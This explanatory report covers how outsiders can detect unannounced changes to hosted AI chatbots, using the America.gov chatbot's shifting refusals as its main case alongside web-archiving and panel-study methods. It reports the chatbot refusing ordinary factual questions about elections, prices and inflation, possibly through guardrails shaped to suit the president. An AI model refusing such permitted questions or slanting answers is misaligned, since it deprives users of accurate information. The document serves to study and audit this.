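# Detecting silent changes in the answers of hosted AI models

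## How a hosted model can change while its name stays the same

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a provider's servers and that people reach through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it questions. The provider can alter the model, or the software around it, without changing the name users see. A silent change is an alteration that affects the model's behaviour and that the provider does not announce at the time. To detect one from outside, researchers and journalists put the same questions to the service repeatedly, keep the answers, and work out whether a difference comes from an alteration, from news in the world or from chance. Many people now get political facts from such services. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans used AI to get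 the news at least occasionally. The paper also notes that if nobody asked a model a question last week, researchers cannot find out now what it would have answered then.

### The America.gov chatbot

President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. For now it is a chatbot that answers questions in plain language from about 29,000 government websites. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), the White House's National Design Studio built the site, the federal General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, and two commercial models power it, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

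On launch day, the US government's new AI chatbot answered a question about widespread voter fraud in the 2020 election by saying that official federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". On 30 September, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". The news agency AFP reported both replies in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

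Other reports complicate this sequence. *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes refusals on the Tuesday itself, while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot refused questions about the election, whether Trump had been impeached and whether he had felony convictions. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) writes that it answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused the same question that afternoon, and was answering questions of this kind again by the evening.

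*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at about 9:15 on Wednesday morning the chatbot refused to answer Lotz's questions about who won in 2020, the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Joe Biden had won. Lotz was getting factual answers again by the time the article appeared that afternoon. According to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), Daniel Dale of CNN found that the chatbot answered a question about inflation on Tuesday but refused to answer it on Wednesday. AFP reported a full answer to a similar question the same day.

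The White House neither confirmed nor denied that the chatbot had been changed, and said America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable federal information. The GSA did not immediately respond to Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails, the rules and filters that limit its output. Dale concluded that the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, gave Lotz three explanations that don't require a decision to change it. A question may be so close to the limit of what the model treats as too political that the response varies by chance, Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently, or the site may serve a stored reply, since it keeps some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, founding director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation,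 also said chance was possible, but added that guardrails could be shaping the output to suit the president or the president's party.

The timing of the refusals fits rather poorly with random refusal at a constant rate. Several newsrooms got answers on many subjects early on, and the refusals then came in clusters, on questions as different as grocery prices and Obama's birthplace. Something in the service probably changed, perhaps more than once. But the published accounts do not include how often each reporter asked, and it is impossible to tell from the replies alone whether someone edited an instruction, engineers turned on a filter for some users, or traffic moved from one model to the other.

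### The layers between a question and its answer

The model is only one part of a service like America.gov. The core of the model is its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how it responds to text. A provider can change the weights by training the model further (fine-tuning) or by replacing it with another model. Many companies publish notes on new models, as Metaxa and Engler observe, but a provider can always fine-tune a model without announcing it.

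A deployer, an organisation that builds its own service on someone else's model, can replace the model without renaming the service. The US State Department did this with its internal chatbot, StateChat. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), which draws on an internal document, the department moved StateChat from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after Trump directed agencies on 27 February to drop Anthropic's tools. The switch moved the chatbot's data cutoff back to May 2024, so a question about anything later could get a worse answer than it had the month before.

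The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider or deployer puts before every user's question. The model processes these instructions as text, together with the question, so an edit can take effect at the next request without retraining. Metaxa and Engler write that companies are inconsistent about disclosing such edits. America.gov's chatbot replied to Lotz, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions". A fuller reply would have been weak evidence of what the prompt contained, because a model can produce a plausible but false description of its own instructions.

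Filters are separate programs that check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails are common examples. Filters can alter the instructions that reach the model or block a request, so two services that advertise the same model may behave differently. It is often hard to tell from outside whether a restriction comes from a filter or from something else. Google restricted Gemini's responses about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024, after officials from five states complained about false ballot deadlines, Grok began opening its answers about elections with a line that sent users to Vote.gov. The chatbot kept its name, and the line could have come from the system prompt, a filter or the design of the page.

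Routing means sending each request to one of several models, based on the request's subject or difficulty, the cost, or the server load. The launch coverage of America.gov does not explain how the site divides questions between Gemini and Grok. Two people who ask the same question a minute apart may get replies from different models, or one may get a reply the site stored an hour earlier.

Many services also search the web or a collection of documents and give the model passages from the results along with the question. A memory feature can store a person's job, location and preferences and add them to later chats, so two people who type the same words may be sending the model different requests. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in 2024, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others followed.

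The last component is the inference software, which runs the weights on the provider's chips. Engineers revise it to save time or money, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits (quantisation), and a revision can change the output slightly. Hardware also affects which model a user gets. Metaxa and Engler point out that a model on a phone, such as Gemini Nano, is likely to be smaller and less capable than one in the cloud.

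| Layer | Who can change it | Would the model's name show it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The provider, by retraining; the deployer, by switching models | Only where the user sees an exact version name |
| System prompt | Provider and deployer | No |
| Input and output filters | Provider and deployer | No |
| Routing | Whoever operates the router, provider or deployer | Only if the service states which model replied |
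| Stored answers | Whoever operates the service | No |
| Web search and documents | Provider or deployer (the search tool); site owners (the pages) | No |
| User memory | The user, and the provider that designs the feature | No |
| Inference software and hardware | The provider, or a cloud company that runs the model for it | No |

Investigators can sometimes trace a changed answer to one layer by keeping the other layers fixed, though this is much harder in an app than through an API.

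### Aliases and dated versions

An alias is a stable model name that the provider can point at a new version at any time. A dated version is a name that includes a date or number and that the provider offers as fixed. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's API offered gpt-4o as an alias and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a dated version. Software that requests the alias gets whichever version it currently points to, so developers can get a new version without changing their code. But someone comparing answers over several months may be comparing different models under the same name. Some APIs return the exact version name with each reply, and it is worth saving.

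When a provider offers a dated version of a model, it normally promises only that the weights will stay the same. Filters, search results and inference software can still change under the same name, and outsiders can't inspect the weights to confirm the promise. Providers also retire old versions, after which nobody outside the company can send them new prompts.

People who use an app seldom get to choose a dated version of the model. They see a product name, and America.gov does not show them even the model's name. The site is powered by Gemini and Grok, but each name covers a family of many versions, so the names do not identify the model behind a particular answer.

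### Announced, silent and world-driven change

The GSA announced changes in fine detail for an earlier chatbot, which it built in 2019 for the website USA.gov (*USA.gov Uses Human-Centered Design to Roll Out AI Chatbot*, 2019). In a blog post on the first round of updates, USAGov (2019) told readers that the opening message now asked people to "select" an option rather than "tap" a button. A user who noticed the new word could look up the change.

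The White House's remark that America.gov will continue to be updated is not an announcement in this sense, because it gives neither the date nor the content of any update. If someone did alter the chatbot on 29 September, the change was silent. Timing is part of the definition because a provider that explains a change three weeks later has left users without notice for those three weeks.

Answers can also change because the information behind them has changed. The answer to Legum's question about grocery prices depends on figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every month, so a chatbot that uses them should answer differently when they change. With America.gov, it is harder to separate changes in the information from changes to the chatbot, because one government controls both the chatbot and its sources. On launch day the site called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department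 of Defense, although Trump had signed an order to rebrand the department as the Department of War. If agencies rewrote enough of their pages, that answer could change without anyone changing the chatbot. An observer who stored only the answers could not tell whether the chatbot or its sources had changed.

Drift is the broader term. It means any lasting change in the answers a service gives to the same questions, whatever the cause. A refusal that appears in the afternoon and is gone by evening is too brief to count as drift.

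### Why identical requests bring different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

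p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high temperature spreads it out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply to the question about election fraud can begin only with "Official" or "I", and that their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.70 and 0.30. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.84 and 0.16, and at temperature 2 they become 0.60 and 0.40. The first token largely determines the rest of the reply, since "Official" leads to federal assessments and "I" leads to "do not provide political commentary". A single random draw can therefore determine whether the user gets a factual answer or a refusal, which explains Nesting's remark about questions on the edge.

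The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, here −0.36 for "Official" and −1.20 for "I". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total log probability of about −2.1, or a probability of 0.12, so that exact answer comes back only about one time in eight even though one token dominates at every step. Some APIs return log probabilities with the answer, but chat apps generally do not show them. An observer who has them can see from very few requests that the probability of "I" has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, instead of having to ask many times and count.

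At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, which should give the same text every time but often does not. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference that small can change which one scores higher, and all the text after that point may then differ. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the wording of an answer. Randomness can also affect the substance. Metaxa and Engler note that it can significantly change which speech a model labels as toxic.

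### What two different answers prove

Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain question 30 percent of the time and nobody changes the model. A reporter asks the question once on Tuesday and once on Wednesday. The probability of getting one answer and one refusal is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The probability of getting an answer first and then a refusal, the order that looks like censorship, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or about one in five.

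Rarer refusals produce the same pattern when enough people are looking. If a model refuses 5 percent of the time, the probability of an answer followed by a refusal is 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 0.05. If a hundred people each ask once a day for two days, about five will get an answer and then a refusal, which gives them a striking pair of screenshots to post. The ninety or so who get an answer both times will have no change to report.

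Repeating the question makes it easier to distinguish a real change from chance. If the reporter asks ten times on each day and gets ten answers on Tuesday and ten refusals on Wednesday, a constant refusal rate of 30 percent would produce that result with probability 0.7¹⁰ × 0.3¹⁰, about one in six million, so a change is a much better explanation. Chance fairly often produces smaller gaps, such as eight answers out of ten on one day and five out of ten on the next. Distinguishing these gaps from real change requires a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same source.

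All of this assumes that the model generates each reply independently. On America.gov, twenty requests within an hour may return the same stored reply twenty times, and those replies count as only one sample. A reporter there would need to space requests more than two hours apart.

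## How web archives and newsrooms record changes to published text

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, has copied public web pages since 1996. Anyone can look up the copies through its Wayback Machine, which reached one trillion pages in October 2025. Journalists use these copies and their own tools to show that a newspaper, an agency or a politician changed a text without notice. Much of this method also works for chatbots, but a single stored answer is much weaker evidence than a single stored page.

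### From crawl to replay

A web archive collects pages with a crawler, a program that requests them from a website's server much as a browser would. The archivist gives the crawler a list of addresses. The crawler fetches each page with the images and scripts it needs, and adds any new links it finds to its queue. To watch for changes, the archivist sends the crawler back to the same addresses on a schedule. A website can refuse the crawler, as several large publishers now do because they fear AI scraping.

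Each visit produces a capture, which is a stored copy with the time and other details needed to interpret it. The Wayback Machine writes the time as fourteen digits in the capture's address, so 20260908045911 means 04:59:11 on 8 September 2026, universal time. That capture shows the Environmental Protection Agency's home page for climate change research. It appears in *EPA's Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (2026), a post by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a North American network that monitors US federal websites. A second capture, from 15:58:22 on 10 September, shows the same address after the agency took the page down. The two captures alone place the removal within a 59-hour period. Hourly visits would have narrowed that to one hour.

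Archives generally store captures in WARC (Web ARChive) files, a format that has been an international standard since 2009. According to the Library of Congress' *WARC, Web ARChive file format*, a WARC file is a chain of records, each with a header that gives its date, type and length, followed by the content. In the specification from the IIPC, a consortium of web-archiving institutions, a "response" record holds what the server sent back and a "request" record holds what the crawler sent. The request matters because a server can send different pages to different browsers. A WARC file can also hold the crawler's network address, the server's status code and the purpose of the crawl. If the material is the same as on an earlier visit, the crawler can write a short "revisit" record instead of storing a second copy, which gives the archive evidence that the page had not changed.

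Replay software shows an old page by looking up its address and time in the WARC files and giving the browser the stored response, as Archive-It's *The stack* explains. The page and its images came from separate requests, so a replayed page sometimes combines parts from different days.

Several archives may hold copies of one page, and a reader needs a way to ask for it by date. Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson (2013), in *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States*, specified the Memento protocol for this purpose. A memento is a capture that preserves an earlier state of a page. In the most common arrangement, the lookup has five steps:

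1. The browser requests the page's ordinary address and adds the date it wants, such as 31 May 2007 at 20:35.
2. The server replies with a link to a TimeGate, a service that has at least part of the page's history.
3. The browser sends the date to the TimeGate.
4. The TimeGate selects a capture, often the nearest in time, and returns its address. It also links to a TimeMap, a list of all the captures the server has of that page.
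5. The browser fetches the capture, which carries its own date, perhaps 30 May 2007 at 18:47.

Under the protocol, an archive that dates a capture also promises that its content will no longer change. The reader in this example asked for the page as it stood on Thursday evening and got a capture from Wednesday evening. If someone edited the page in between, the reader has the wrong text, but can at least see from the date that the capture is a day too early.

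### How a diff marks what changed

A diff is a comparison of two versions of a text that marks additions, removals and alterations. The usual method treats each version as a list of units, which can be words, lines or characters. It looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of units that appears in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The software marks the remaining units in the old version as removed and those in the new version as added.

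Take two invented sentences:

- Old: The review found no fraud that changed the outcome.
- New: The review found fraud that changed the outcome.

Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the old sentence and the first j words of the new one. L is 0 when i or j is 0. Otherwise

L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1, if word i of the old sentence is the same as word j of the new one

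L(i, j) = max(L(i−1, j), L(i, j−1)), if the words differ

The software fills in a table of these values, starting from the shortest pieces. The old sentence has nine words and the new one eight, so the last value is L(9, 8) = 8. Tracing the table backwards recovers the eight shared words and leaves "no" as the only removal. A diff of an m-word text and an n-word text marks m + n − 2L words, here 9 + 8 − 16 = 1.

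The diff marks one word, although the meaning has reversed. Suppose instead the new sentence is "No fraud that changed the outcome turned up in the review". If the software ignores capitalization, the longest common subsequence is "no fraud that changed the outcome", which is six words long. The diff marks 9 + 11 − 12 = 8 words, although the two sentences mean the same.

Small edits to real news articles can also change their meaning. *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, by Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues, describes an article about Russian occupation officials moving about 60,000 people from Kherson to the "western" side of the Dnipro river. The publisher later changed "western" to "eastern", an edit that a program ranking edits by size would have put near the bottom.

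### News articles that change after publication

Eric Price, Greg Price and Jennifer 8. Lee built NewsDiffs at a hackathon in June 2012. The site repeatedly fetched articles from outlets including the New York Times, CNN, the BBC and Politico, extracted the plain text, stored every version and published the diffs. Price and Sullivan (2013) report in *NewsDiffs* that adding another outlet took about an hour and 30 to 40 lines of code.

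Price and Sullivan give an example of the problem from before the site existed. A Times article on the Occupy Wall Street protests first opened by reporting that police had arrested dozens of demonstrators "after allowing them onto the bridge". The Times then rewrote the opening without those words. They suppose the old text survived because somebody had left it open in a browser tab. The reporter argued in defence that the body of the article was consistent, but readers could hardly judge that without the earlier version.

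By March 2013 NewsDiffs was tracking 62,000 articles, 28,000 of them from the Times. Price and Sullivan found that 44 percent of articles had changed at least once and 15 percent at least three times, while 9 percent had official corrections. In sections such as sports and world news, 55 to 60 percent of articles changed, compared with 20 to 30 percent in opinion, books and fashion. Most edits were harmless, such as a moved paragraph or a new headline.

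During the 2012 presidential campaign, the New York Times published an article critical of Mitt Romney's response to the attacks in Benghazi. The first version included a campaign adviser's remark that Romney seemed to have "forgotten the first rule in a crisis". Two hours later the Times put a new article on the same subject at the same address, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *Why ‘diffing’ could make news organizations more transparent* (2015). In February 2013 the site NewsDiffs also recorded the Times adding paragraphs to its obituary of Ed Koch, a former mayor of New York, about his failure to address the AIDS crisis. CJR's *Tracking the NYT’s evolving Koch obit* (2013) credits NewsDiffs with making those revisions visible.

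In a later, larger study of the practice, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues collected 608,723 articles over nine months. They fetched each one soon after publication and again at the end of the study, and found that 27 percent had changed. They could not detect edits that a publisher reversed between the two captures, so the true share is probably higher. At most of the 17 publishers, 15 to 25 percent of the changed paragraphs in a sample did not follow from the originals. The researchers used the language model GPT-3 to classify the paragraphs and found it about 90 percent accurate when checked against their own reading.

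### Government pages

EDGI has documented changes to federal environmental websites since 2016. *Climate of Suppression* (Pacenza, Gehrke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group worked after President Trump's second inauguration. The team chose 4,429 pages based partly on its own analysis of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the new administration, and partly on advice from partner organisations. EDGI or the Internet Archive captured each page every other weekday and stored it as a WARC file. Software compared the newest version with an earlier one and flagged differences that might matter. Human reviewers then discarded typo corrections, routine news updates and code changes that visitors could not see.

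In six months they recorded 879 important changes on 639 pages. On 14 February 2025, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency deleted its entire environmental justice site. Other changes were subtler. The agency kept the term "vulnerable community" on a page of definitions but rewrote the definition to remove any mention of factors such as income or race. A search for deleted keywords would have missed that edit. On other pages the agency replaced the heading "Environmental Justice and Equity" with "Population Impacts" and left the paragraphs underneath unchanged.

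EDGI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives totals of more than 5,000 pages and more than 900 important changes for the year. Each entry in EDGI's public database links to the page's code before and after the change and includes an analyst's description. The *Federal Environmental Web Tracker About Page* defines the date in each entry as the day EDGI's monitoring system captured the change, so the agency may have made the edit earlier. An entry also records whether the change affected a page's content, access to information, or both. Removing a page or a link reduces access, and the closest equivalent in a chatbot is a new refusal.

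EDGI recorded 632 important changes in the first 100 days of Trump's second term, compared with 371 in the first 100 days of his first term in 2017, when it was monitoring more than 25,000 pages, according to Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025). The rate was about 14 changes per 100 pages in 2025 and 1.5 in 2017. The choice of pages could explain much of this difference, since the team chose the 2025 list partly by predicting what the administration would target. The rise in the raw count is harder to dismiss, because monitoring more pages in 2025 could only have found more changes.

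A missing page has not always been deleted. Lobo, Bounegru and Gray, writing on the Internet Archive's blog, analysed about 8,600 news articles that involved the Wayback Machine. In one case, broken links on a government website set off a conspiracy theory about secrecy, but the pages still existed and the links pointed to outdated servers.

### Deleted posts, company terms and citations

Politwoops published posts that politicians had deleted from Twitter. The Open State Foundation created it in the Netherlands in 2010, the Sunlight Foundation brought it to the United States in 2012, and ProPublica took over the US version in November 2016. The software collected posts from a list of politicians through Twitter's API and checked whether each post still existed. ProPublica's *Politwoops* warned that this process could miss some posts and deletions. Staff screened out deletions that only fixed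 a typo, a link or a username, as the Sunlight Foundation's *Eulogy for Politwoops* (2015) explains. In 2014 Politwoops recorded six politicians deleting posts that had welcomed the release of Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban. They deleted the posts after questions arose about whether Bergdahl had deserted, PBS reported.

The project depended on Twitter, whose service it monitored. The company cut off the Sunlight Foundation's access in 2015. Changes to the service after Elon Musk bought Twitter ended the tracking permanently, according to a February 2023 ProPublica notice quoted by Truth or Fiction. ProPublica now offers only a partial copy of the database, made in 2025.

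Open Terms Archive, which began in the French foreign ministry in 2020, tracks the terms of service and privacy policies of online companies. It saves the original web version of each document separately from a clean text version used for comparison. If the extraction drops a paragraph, staff can rerun it on the original. A chatbot monitor also needs to store raw answers separately, so that it can process them again if the program that cleaned or labelled them proves faulty.

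Perma.cc, which the Harvard Law School Library launched in 2013, saves web pages on request. A judge or scholar who cites a page submits its address and receives a permanent link to a stored copy. Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig had found that about half the links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the cited material. Under this system, the person who relies on a text is responsible for saving it, which would also be a sensible rule for anyone who quotes a chatbot.

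### Corrections as a standard for announcing changes

News organisations have norms for telling readers about changes, but do not always follow them. In July 2015 the New York Times reported that Hillary Clinton was the subject of a criminal investigation. She was not its subject, and the investigation was not criminal. NewsDiffs recorded that the paper made its first substantial change two hours after publication, but the paper did not add a correction until more than 12 hours after the original version went online. Margaret Sullivan, then the paper's public editor, wrote: "Just revising the story, and figuring out the corrections later, doesn't cut it." By that standard, a publisher should announce a substantive change as soon as it makes one.

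Arthur Brisbane, an earlier public editor, told CJR that changing published copy is not wrong in itself, but editors should explain changes that raise questions. He favoured showing selected changes because a complete list would be cumbersome. Nobody in the discussion proposed replacing corrections with diffs. A reader who sees hundreds of highlighted edits can't easily tell an added comma from the deletion of the word "criminal".

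Few edits get a useful notice. Tsoukaladelis and colleagues found some kind of update notice on 40.5 percent of changed articles, but explicit corrections or editor's notes on fewer than 5 percent on average. Most of the other notices were what the researchers call technical notices, such as the word "Updated" beside the time. At some publishers, most articles carried this tag even where the researchers had detected no change, so readers could learn almost nothing from it. At The Guardian, readers had to click on the timestamp to see that an article had been modified.

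The BBC eventually explained its changes to an article about a supposedly telepathic parrot. In 2006 it removed the claim of telepathy without a correction, and in May 2007 it replaced the whole article. That August it added a note explaining that the original had contained inaccuracies and linking to the old version in the Wayback Machine. The note was late, but it gave a reason and let readers check the change themselves. A comparable note for a chatbot would give the time of the change, the part of the service it affected, the reason, and examples of answers before and after. The White House's remark that America.gov "will continue to be updated" is closer to a bare "Updated" tag than to such a note.

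### Where a chatbot differs from a web page

A web page exists before anyone archives it, so a crawler that first visits in 2025 can still collect text that an agency last edited in 2019. Someone who starts recording a chatbot late can't collect its earlier answers this way, because an answer exists only if someone asks for it.

Most visitors to a page also see much the same text, although websites adapt pages to a visitor's location or account, and some newspapers test two headlines at once. There is usually one main text, so a capture of it is good evidence of what the public could read. Memento relies on this when it defines a capture as the state that a page had at time T.

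At time T, a chatbot has a probability distribution over possible answers, P_T(answer | q, s, u), rather than a single text that could be its state. Here q is the question, s is the settings and u is user information, which may include a location, an earlier conversation or a stored memory. A capture is one answer drawn from that distribution for one user. A silent change alters the distribution, and an archivist has to infer the change from the captured answers.

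A single capture can miss even a large change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's update raises the refusal rate for a question from 5 percent to 50 percent. An observer who asks once before the update and once after it will see no refusals almost half the time (0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475). If the observer asks ten times after the update, the chance of seeing three or more refusals is about 95 percent. At the old refusal rate, it would be only about 1 percent.

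A web crawler discovers pages by following links, so it can collect material whose importance nobody foresaw. A chatbot's possible answers are not linked to one another, so somebody has to write the questions in advance, and the record will contain nothing about subjects they left out.

### What to keep and what to replace

Fixed schedules also work for monitoring chatbots, and they matter more there because a missed day's answers cannot be collected later. For this reason, the Internet Archive has begun asking chatbots questions every day. A regular record can also refute a false accusation. During a bushfire crisis in Australia, a disinformation campaign claimed that the Greens party had changed a policy statement, but archived pages showed that it had not. A monitor that publishes only the changes it finds would not provide that kind of evidence.

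Timestamps and the WARC practice of storing the request with the response are also useful for recording chatbot answers. The request must include the exact wording, the model name, the settings and whatever the observer knows about the account and location. The rule against altering a capture later applies unchanged.

Public diffs are still useful because they let readers check a claim without having to trust the person who found the change. MITH, a digital humanities institute at the University of Maryland, describes a tool called diffengine that posts each edit to a news article with links to the old and new copies at the Internet Archive. A chatbot monitor can do the same by publishing all the answers from both waves, or complete rounds of questions. A hand-picked pair of answers could make chance variation look like a new policy. EDGI's practice of having people review what the software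 flags also works for chatbots, as does the correction note.

An observer needs to repeat each request in every wave instead of capturing a single answer. Detecting smaller changes takes more repeats, and the requests must be far enough apart to avoid stored replies.

Word-level diffs are unsuitable for most answers from AI models. On a web page, any difference in the visible text normally means that a person or program changed it, but two answers from an unchanged model may differ in almost every sentence. Detecting a change in the model therefore requires comparing groups of answers by their claims or by whether the model refused. Ordinary diffs still work for fixed text around a chatbot, including release notes, usage policies and any system prompt that a company publishes. They can also identify a stock refusal, such as America.gov's line about not providing political commentary, if it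 recurs word for word.

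## Choosing the questions to ask again and again

Anyone who monitors a chatbot has to choose the questions before knowing which answers will change. A question panel is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to a model repeatedly, and each complete round is a wave. Metaxa and Engler compare this work with social science panels, in which researchers collect data from people over time to study education, family finances or the labour market. Chatbot research has no common questionnaire. According to *Polistemics* (2026), no standardised audit exists for chatbots as sources of political information. Most research teams write their own questions, so their results are hard to combine into one series.

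### The 2024 election study

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 phrasings, making 12,606 prompts. They also asked 32 questions from standard tests. The models gave more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025).

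Eight of the models had no internet access: three from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and one from Google. Perplexity's model had built-in web search, and the team made three more online models by adding a Google search tool to models it was already testing. The offline models are useful because news cannot reach them, so a lasting change in their answers has to come from the provider or from the researchers' own software.

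The team sorted its questions by what ought to make the answers move:

- **Only a change to the model (158 questions).** These include "When is the 2024 US presidential election?", how to register to vote, what each candidate did before 2024, and how the models describe their own behaviour. The team calls them endogenous.
- **A change to the model or events in the campaign (415 questions).** These cover the candidates' controversies, who will win each state, how voters will answer exit polls, and who would best handle the economy. The team calls them exogenous.
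- **A general change to the model, unrelated to elections (32 baseline questions).** The team took eight questions from each of four test sets, covering school arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine.

Baseline questions are controls, so their answers should not change with the news or with political policy. If a provider adds a filter for election topics, the question about the election date may start to produce refusals while the answers to arithmetic questions stay the same. If the provider replaces the whole model, both may change.

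The team asked most questions daily, but to save money it asked the baseline questions and the 113 questions about the models themselves only once a week. As a result, it could date a change in the baseline answers only to within a week. When the team averaged daily and weekly questions together, the line on the graph also rose and fell every seven days, only because the mix of questions in the average changed.

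The study cost $33,482, or less than a third of a cent per answer. Of that, $13,779 went to Anthropic and $7,222 to OpenAI. OpenAI and Google also contributed $11,300 in credits. Using 22 phrasings made the study 22 times as expensive. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating an identical prompt 15 to 25 times, which would have cost about the same. Cen's team learned how much wording matters, but because it collected only one answer per wording per wave, it could not measure how much answers to the same wording vary within a day.

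### Reading four months of answers

To compare millions of open-ended answers, the team turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Its software produced 384 numbers per answer. The cosine distance between two embeddings u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For each model and question, the team averaged the embeddings over the whole study and measured how far each day's answer lay from that average. It then averaged the distances over a category of questions and plotted them by date.

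As an invented example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and an answer's embedding is (1, 0) for 60 days and (0.8, 0.6) for the next 40. The average is (0.92, 0.24). The distance from this average is 0.03 before the switch and 0.07 after, so the graph shows a step. But if the switch comes after exactly 50 of the 100 days, the average is (0.9, 0.3), midway between the two answers. Both distances are then 0.05, and the graph stays flat. In a study that ran from 23 July to 12 November, a clean switch around the midpoint, 17 September, could have been nearly invisible. The method also needs the complete data, so it cannot raise an alarm during monitoring. Measuring each wave against a fixed early period would avoid both problems.

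The graphs of the offline models show steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last step appears only for GPT-4o and is explained by OpenAI's switch of the alias gpt-4o to a newer dated version, so the method detected a known change. The team found no explanation for the other two steps.

The unexplained changes were small but persistent. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began its answer to one question about the popular vote with "It's not possible to accurately predict", and afterwards with "I apologize, but I cannot predict". The same model declined to forecast the vote by income on both 24 and 25 September, but on the 25th it added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic.

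The step on 3 September may have come from the study's own software. Several Claude and GPT models shifted together, mainly on predictions and exit polls, and two rival companies are unlikely to have made similar changes on the same day. The team had also requested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku by dated version. According to a footnote, the study's Perplexity queries went to a different model name from 3 September, so somebody may have been editing the software that day. A small edit to the prediction and exit-poll questions would explain why the answers to those questions changed and the answers about the election process did not. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no step, which counts against this explanation, although its answers were noisy enough to hide a small one. Researchers can check for this problem by also sending the panel to a model they have downloaded and run themselves, because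 any shift in its answers would come from their own software.

Answers also fluctuated from day to day, even though the team set the temperature to zero for the offline models. The team could not identify the source, but one candidate is rounding differences from processing requests in batches. Cen and colleagues also report gradual drift, though their worked examples all show step changes or irregular fluctuation.

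In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the step on 24 September appeared in the event-related questions but not in the stable ones, although the model was offline and could not have seen any news. A panel made only of plain factual questions would have missed it. When one answer is overwhelmingly likely, as with the date of an election, a small change in the model makes almost no difference to the text. The same change can determine whether the model answers or refuses a borderline question. Borderline questions are therefore more sensitive to changes in the model, while plain factual questions let an observer check whether voters are getting correct information.

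A short limit on answer length can hide changes. The online version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed not to have the sudden changes found in the offline version. But the team had cut every answer off after 128 tokens, and many of the online answers ended while the model was still restating the question. These fragments looked alike whatever the full answer would have been.

### Control questions on the same day

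Control questions can help show which subjects a change affects, as happened by chance in a later study. For *AI and Elections* (2026), researchers at the US nonprofit States United put standard voter questions to ChatGPT and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Around 2 February 2026, Google began replacing its summaries for election questions with a list of links. The summaries had averaged 224.5 words, and the text of the new replies was nine words long. Spot checks on the same days found that questions on other subjects still got summaries, so the change seems to have applied mainly to elections. The election summaries came back on some later dates and disappeared again, and a daily set of control questions would have shown whether other subjects followed the same pattern.

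The timing spoiled another comparison. The researchers wanted to know whether Google answered differently for an account with a history of reading election-sceptic websites, but they collected all 79 answers for that account after the format had begun to change, so they could not separate the effect of the account from the effect of the date. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes software that avoids this problem by running an experiment's conditions in random order, which makes a provider's update less likely to affect only one condition.

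### When a candidate withdraws

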